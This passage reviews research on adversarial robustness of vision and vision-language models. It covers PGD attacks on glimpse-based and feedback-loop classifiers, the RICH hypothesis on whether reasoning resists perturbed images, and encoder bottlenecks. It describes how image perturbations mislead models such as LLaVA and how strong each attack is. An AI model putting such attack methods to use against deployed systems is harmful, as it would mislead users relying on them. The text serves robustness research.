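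Choi and colleagues trained this model without adversarial examples, so its results show the effect of glimpses alone. They attacked the model over 12 glimpses with 100 steps of PGD, averaging gradients over 40 random variations in where it looked. On 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, an untargeted attack with ε = 0.002 (about 0.5/255) fooled the retina model on 28.7% of images and an ordinary static network on 90.1%. At ε = 0.007, the attack fooled them on 79.2% and 99.6%. S3TA without adversarial training did no better than the static network, and the attack fooled it on 94.4% of images at the smaller bound. An adversarially trained static network was the most robust model compared.

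Targeted attacks succeeded less often when the retina model continued to 24 glimpses. But the attacker had optimized the perturbation only for the first 12, so the later glimpses tested how well it transferred to new views. Choi and colleagues say that this helps only against attackers who cannot tell where the model will look next, and a white-box attacker would optimize the perturbation for all 24 glimpses.

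The attack on the first 12 glimpses may also be incomplete. The model samples each glimpse's location at random, and ordinary gradients do not pass through that sampling, so the team trained the choice of location by reinforcement learning. PGD can change what each glimpse contains, but its gradients probably provide little information about how to move the next one. SPSA was much weaker than PGD on this model, so its results do not show whether a better attack exists.

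### Feedback that corrects the input

Rafid and Sandu (2023), in *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops*, let the classifier's output change its input. A controller network g estimates the perturbation from the first prediction, subtracts it from the image and runs the classifier f again:

$$\hat y = f\big(x - g(f(x))\big)$$

The idea comes from control theory, where a controller compares a system's output with a reference value, as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. The controller used here is not given the correct label to compare against. Its simpler version for CIFAR-10 receives only the ten class scores and predicts 3,072 changes to the image. Two perturbed images with the same scores therefore get the same correction, even if their perturbations differ.

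During training, PGD attacked the combined network, including the controller and both passes of the classifier. Rafid and Sandu list the attacks they used in testing but do not specify whether the gradients for those attacks also passed through the correction. The next table gives their accuracies under 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network and images | Standard adversarial training | With feedback |
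|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.12% | 59.46% |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 48.83% | 72.77% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 29.99% | 30.13% |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 45.60% | 45.28% |

Rafid and Sandu's 24-point gain on CIFAR-10 disappears on CIFAR-100, so it needs much harder testing. If the 72.77% is accurate, a network trained for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone scored well above the 64.20% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached in 2021 without outside data. Rafid and Sandu ran neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack. Their training also alternates between clean and perturbed images, a mixture that made Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks look more robust under short attacks than under long ones.

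Even at face value, the result gives little support to longer loops, because repeating the correction did not significantly improve robust accuracy.

### The RICH hypothesis

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in text. They can spend more computation on an answer by writing out intermediate reasoning. McDonald, Lei, Bartoldson and colleagues started from a puzzling finding by Zaremba and colleagues in early 2025 that longer reasoning protected OpenAI's o1 against many text attacks but did much less against perturbed images. On one set of perturbed images, attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most.

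In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed that inference computation increases robustness more when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. A model trained on perturbed images should still be able to follow instructions when given one, and reasoning can then build on that ability.

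One study compared three versions of LLaVA-v1.5: the original, with no adversarial training; FARE, whose image encoder was fine-tuned on perturbations of up to 2/255; and Delta2, which was adversarially trained at 8/255 in both its encoder and its later instruction training. In one white-box experiment, PGD tried to make the model give the wrong shape, color or texture for an object. The defender added a sentence that gave the right answer and told the model to believe the text over the image, and repeated it up to five times. With perturbations of up to 64/255, the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the model rose from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 for the original LLaVA.

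This fits the hypothesis, but the model used the extra computation to reread the correct answer, which adds evidence as well as processing time. The number of steps also measures how long an attack takes rather than whether a perturbation exists. The altered images are more informative. To make Delta2 answer "cube" for a soccer ball, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube, and the added text made the required change more obvious. Noise that left the ball's shape intact was enough for the original LLaVA.

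### Reasoning about attacked photographs

A second experiment tested actual reasoning on 200 photographs from Attack-Bard, a set of images perturbed using other models with ε = 16/255. The models either answered directly or described the image first. The small models chose from 30 labels and the two large ones from 1,000.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
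|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

McDonald and colleagues emphasize that only FARE and Delta2 improved significantly on attacked images, at a threshold of 0.01. But the original LLaVA's gain had a p-value of 0.042 and was only three points (six images) smaller than FARE's.

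With reasoning, the gap between clean and attacked accuracy stayed at 5.5 points for FARE and near zero for Delta2. It widened from 31.5 to 37.5 points for the original LLaVA, and also widened for both large models. Reasoning thus made the robust models better at classifying both clean and attacked photographs, but it undid almost none of the damage from the perturbations. The adversarially trained encoders had already prevented most of that damage.

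McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a 2025 model trained to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images only after its image encoder was adversarially fine-tuned. Versions fine-tuned with smaller perturbations started with higher accuracy under attack but gained less from reasoning. The team suggests that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

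### What later steps can recover

These models, like S3TA, usually run the encoder once. Let E be the encoder and D the part that reasons for T steps about its output. If an attacker finds a perturbation that gives a photograph x the same features as an image x′ of another class, then

$$E(x+\delta) = E(x') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_T(E(x+\delta)) = D_T(E(x')) \quad\text{for every } T$$

If two images produce the same features, no number of later inference steps working from those features can tell them apart. Tramèr and colleagues came close to this when they matched VGG16 features to break deep Bayes. Perturbations usually erase only part of the information, and later steps can make better use of what remains, though they cannot restore what was erased.

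McDonald and colleagues demonstrated the bottleneck by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from early 2025, only a written description of each image. For an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, the original LLaVA described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Delta2 described a black bird that might be a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. Across the attacked images, more reasoning did not help with the original LLaVA's descriptions. A sentence contains far less information than the encoder's features, so the experiment exaggerates the bottleneck in a complete model.

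*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) supports the encoder's importance, since its attack misleads several models using gradients computed only through the image encoder. *Corrupted but Correct* (October 2026) complicates the explanation. It finds that perturbations damage the encoder's output by similar amounts whether or not the final description is wrong. The language model's layers then amplify the damage for some images and suppress it for others, so the encoder's output must often retain enough information for a correct answer.

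That attack raised the probability of each word in a wrong caption, given the words before it in that caption. It did not directly optimize the captions the model writes on its own, and this mismatch may explain some of the apparent resistance.

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested additional steps more directly in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, which compared three robot controllers that turn images and instructions into movements. One used no reasoning, another wrote out its reasoning, and the third repeatedly updated an internal state. The third was by far the least robust to noise and white-box attacks. The internal loop may not be the cause, since the three models have different architectures, but changing the number of iterations hardly affected the model's robustness.

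None of these 2026 studies repeats McDonald and colleagues' comparison on this year's leading multimodal models, so that comparison covers only models from 2025 and earlier. Larger encoders trained on more data may retain more information under attack.

### A feedforward control with the same budget

Separating the effect of iteration from that of added capacity requires a feedforward control with the same number of parameters, the same computation per image and the same adversarial training budget. The training budget matters because each PGD step during training also runs the recurrent loop. For S3TA, the control would keep the 28 × 28 grid and use the controller's share of parameters and computation for more ordinary layers. The adversarially trained CNN-F of Huang and colleagues also lacks such a control.

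It is better to compare a recurrent network with several static networks than with one, which may be poorly designed for its size. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) presents four adversarially trained residual networks with budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion operations. If a recurrent network were more accurate under attack than the best static networks at the same budget, the advantage would have to come from how it uses its computation.

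*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) reports that a recurrent network with 24 iterations outperformed a feedforward network of equal computational depth under natural image corruption. The experiment did not involve adversarial attacks.

Even a matched control doesn't show whether the extra steps help at test time or only during training. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), most of the improvement on noisy and partly hidden objects was already present on the first pass. Training with feedback had improved the feedforward connections. To test whether the same is true of adversarial robustness, an evaluator would read the same trained network's label after one, four and 16 steps, and design a new attack for each step count.

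For a reasoning model, the equivalent control would be a model that uses the same computation for a larger adversarially trained encoder instead of reasoning tokens. The two models would then be compared on how much accuracy they lose between clean and attacked images.
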